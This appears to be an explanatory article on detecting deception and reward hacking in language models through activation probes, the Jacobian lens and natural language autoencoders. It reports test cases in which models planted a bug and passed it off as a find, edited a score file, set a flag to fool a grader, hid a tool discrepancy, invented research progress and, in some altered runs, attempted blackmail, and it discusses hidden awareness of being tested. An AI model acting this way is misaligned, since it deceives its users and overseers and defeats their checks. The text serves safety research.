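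Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reads the agents' activations. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing the intended work, for example by copying a known solution or exploiting a flaw in the tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied three open models and three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It then compared average activations on simple invented code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and that they worked well outside their training data.

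To check what the direction means, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found a passage about computers built to do well on speed tests and another about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. The direction evidently relates to gaming a measure and isn't just a quirk of the code examples. But both passages only discuss cheating, so an agent that warns its user that a test is easy to cheat on might set off the same probe. Reward hacking also isn't always deceptive, since an agent can exploit a flaw and say so.

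Probes use little enough compute to run throughout training. Goodfire suggests using them during training to pause suspicious runs and find broken tasks that encourage cheating. According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, training a model against a detector may make the model more honest or only weaken the detector.

### Safety tests with the Jacobian lens

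A probe can detect only the property its training examples were labeled for. The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make the model write, needs no examples of deception. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a well-known test in which an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

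As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". At the shutdown announcement it showed "threat" and "survival", and just before the model's reply it showed "leverage" again, along with "threatening". Yet in 180 runs on six versions of the test, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. Any attentive reader of those emails would think of these words. A monitor that treated them as evidence of a plan to blackmail would have raised a false alarm.

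The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments at every token, in the layers where the lens works. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it now attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In the rest it still refrained, usually reasoning that blackmail is wrong. So recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well, though evidently not the only one.

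Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, is cautious about this result. Removing the direction for "test" also makes the model less likely to write "test", and leaving the word out may change its later reasoning. The effect could therefore come partly from the changed text rather than entirely from a judgement the model didn't write down, though Nanda still expects some real effect.

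A case involving Claude Opus 4.5 impressed Nanda more. The model searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results saying Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. From the transcript alone, this might look like loyalty to Anthropic or a simple malfunction. But as the model processed the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection. This explains why it left them out, though the progress it reported was still made up.

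Gurnee and colleagues also examined episodes from Opus 4.6's safety testing. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic".

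Researchers tested the lens on two models that had been deliberately trained to have faults, so they knew what it should find. The first had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, made its reply begin with "I", and counted how often words like "secretly" and "fraud" were among the lens's top ten. These words appeared often, but hardly ever in a version of the model without the training. However, they were already common when the model had been trained only on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, so the lens may only have shown that the model was representing the subject.

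The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI responses, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word. Since the words appeared on arithmetic questions, they reveal a disposition rather than a deceptive answer. That could help a developer decide whether to trust a model, but a monitor couldn't use it to decide which response to block.

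### Turning an activation into sentences

A list of single words leaves a lot to the reader's imagination. If "fake" appears, the model might consider its situation fake, or be faking something itself. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give full sentences. Each consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer that describes an activation and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation from the description alone:

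description = Verbalizer(h)

ĥ = Reconstructor(description)

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train them on text summaries written by another Claude model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples. The researchers measure success by the share of variance recovered, which is one minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the pair has recovered 70 per cent of the variance. After training, the pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent.

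The two models could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The verbalizer's descriptions of activations can be incomplete or false. The part of an activation that mattered most in two-hop questions was a small fraction of its variance, so a description could recover 70 per cent of the variance and still leave out that part. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, because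 nobody has a record of what the model intended.

Researchers can test some of these claims by editing them. In one experiment, a system prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't easily reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

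A similar readout from Claude Mythos Preview shows a case that fits the definition of deception about as closely as any of these. The model had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. Its written reasoning gave no explanation, but the descriptions of its activations presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

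If a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, its good behaviour may mislead the testers, who want to know how it acts when it believes the situation is real. This can happen even if the model isn't deceiving anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6 across 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated a description at each, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

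The measured rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.

Even rare errors add up over 50 descriptions per transcript, so the comparison with ordinary use is essential. Two further checks support the measure. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, the measured rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one.

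The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's written replies than in the descriptions. Sampling only fifty tokens from a reply of thousands may explain part of the gap, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion often omitted it. The researchers conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated.

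### From a suspicion to a finding

The three kinds of detector make different demands and fail in different ways:

| | Probe | Jacobian lens | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Labelled examples | Ordinary text | Long training of two language models |
| Result | A score | A ranking of single tokens | A few short paragraphs |
| Cost per activation | Tiny | Small | About 500 written tokens |
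| Common error | Detects topic, style or role-play | Shows a word without its role | Invents details |

Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about why a model did something, but less useful for confirming them, and would like more data on how often it raises false alarms. The autoencoder also seems more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. When Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they confirmed the explanation by finding examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

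A probe may also be accurate without revealing what the model has concluded. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, studied a model that was judging whether agents had cheated. When agents cheated but gave innocent-looking written reasons, a probe on the judge's activations scored up to 0.98, well ahead of the judge's own verdicts. The judge may have recognised the cheating without reporting it, but a control experiment in the same paper showed that the gap could also come from the probe classifying the agent's actions afresh. Because a probe is trained on labelled cheats, it may use the same evidence better than the judge does. Shiromani and Richter recommend running such a control before interpreting a probe's lead as hidden knowledge.

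### One million responses

Suppose that a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A detector catches 95 per cent of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one flagged response in a hundred is deceptive. For half of them to be deceptive, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest response in 10,500. Tests of deception detectors are usually far too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if a detector made no mistakes on 300 honest examples, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

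The example is also generous, given that the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 19 per cent of false reports at a comparable setting.

A second detector could examine only the flagged responses. Using an autoencoder to describe 50 activations from every response would take about 25 billion tokens, compared with about 250 million for the 10,094 flagged ones. If the second detector kept 90 per cent of the real cases and 1 per cent of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, which people could investigate by hand. But this filtering works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to any discussion of cheating, the second will keep many of the first one's false alarms.

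### A late change or an earlier judgement

If layers refine a single estimate, then when a model lies, the readouts should rank the true answer above the false one through most of the layers and reverse that order near the end. A monitor could look for such reversals, although models also switch away from correct answers when they aren't being deceptive. If layers instead compute distinct steps, the model should first reach a separate judgement, such as "the user shouldn't know this", and later computation should depend on it. Removing that judgement would then make the model more honest.

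An older study, *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, found something that resembles both. In the study, models such as Llama 2 7B answered true-or-false questions under instructions to answer either honestly or "in a lying manner". The activations for the two instructions separated at about layer 8. Activations for true and false statements separated at about layer 13, in the same direction under both instructions. Over the next few layers, the true-false directions for honest and lying answers rotated until they were nearly opposite. This rotation didn't occur in the smallest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters and didn't lie when told to.

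This could be a decision to lie, then an honest judgement, then a reversal, but the study doesn't establish that. The early separation may reflect only the different wording of the instructions. After the turn, the activations may represent the word the model is about to write, which has to be opposite in the two cases. The study also didn't intervene on the activations, and the model didn't have to decide to lie because the user asked it to.

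Spontaneous concealment is more informative, but two methods give different results for when it starts. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and the tool returned 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

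In a very similar case, Gurnee and colleagues found "hiding" in the Jacobian lens before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" immediately after the wrong result. That would put the judgement earlier. However, "hiding" may have come from the system prompt's statement that users couldn't see the tool's output. The autoencoder also read only one layer, about two-thirds of the way up, so it could have missed something the lens picked up at another layer. In the model that exploited scoring biases, an autoencoder at that depth missed the central idea, while one just below the middle found it.

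In these cases the model gave a correct answer but deceived by leaving something out, so the late layers had no honest answer to reverse. A monitor that looks only for reversals would miss this kind of concealment, whichever view is right about ordinary lies.

Interventions show that a model's earlier judgements can change what it does later. Removing a model's recognition that it was being tested led to some blackmail, and changing "reward" to "penalty" led to more odd numbers. Both results fit the distinct-computation view, but the judgements concerned the test and the reward, not whether to deceive. The evidence doesn't show which view is right about deception itself. A direct test would remove "hiding" and "secret" while the model waits for the calculator. If the model then told the user that the tool had returned 492, the concealment would have depended on a judgement it made before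 writing its answer.
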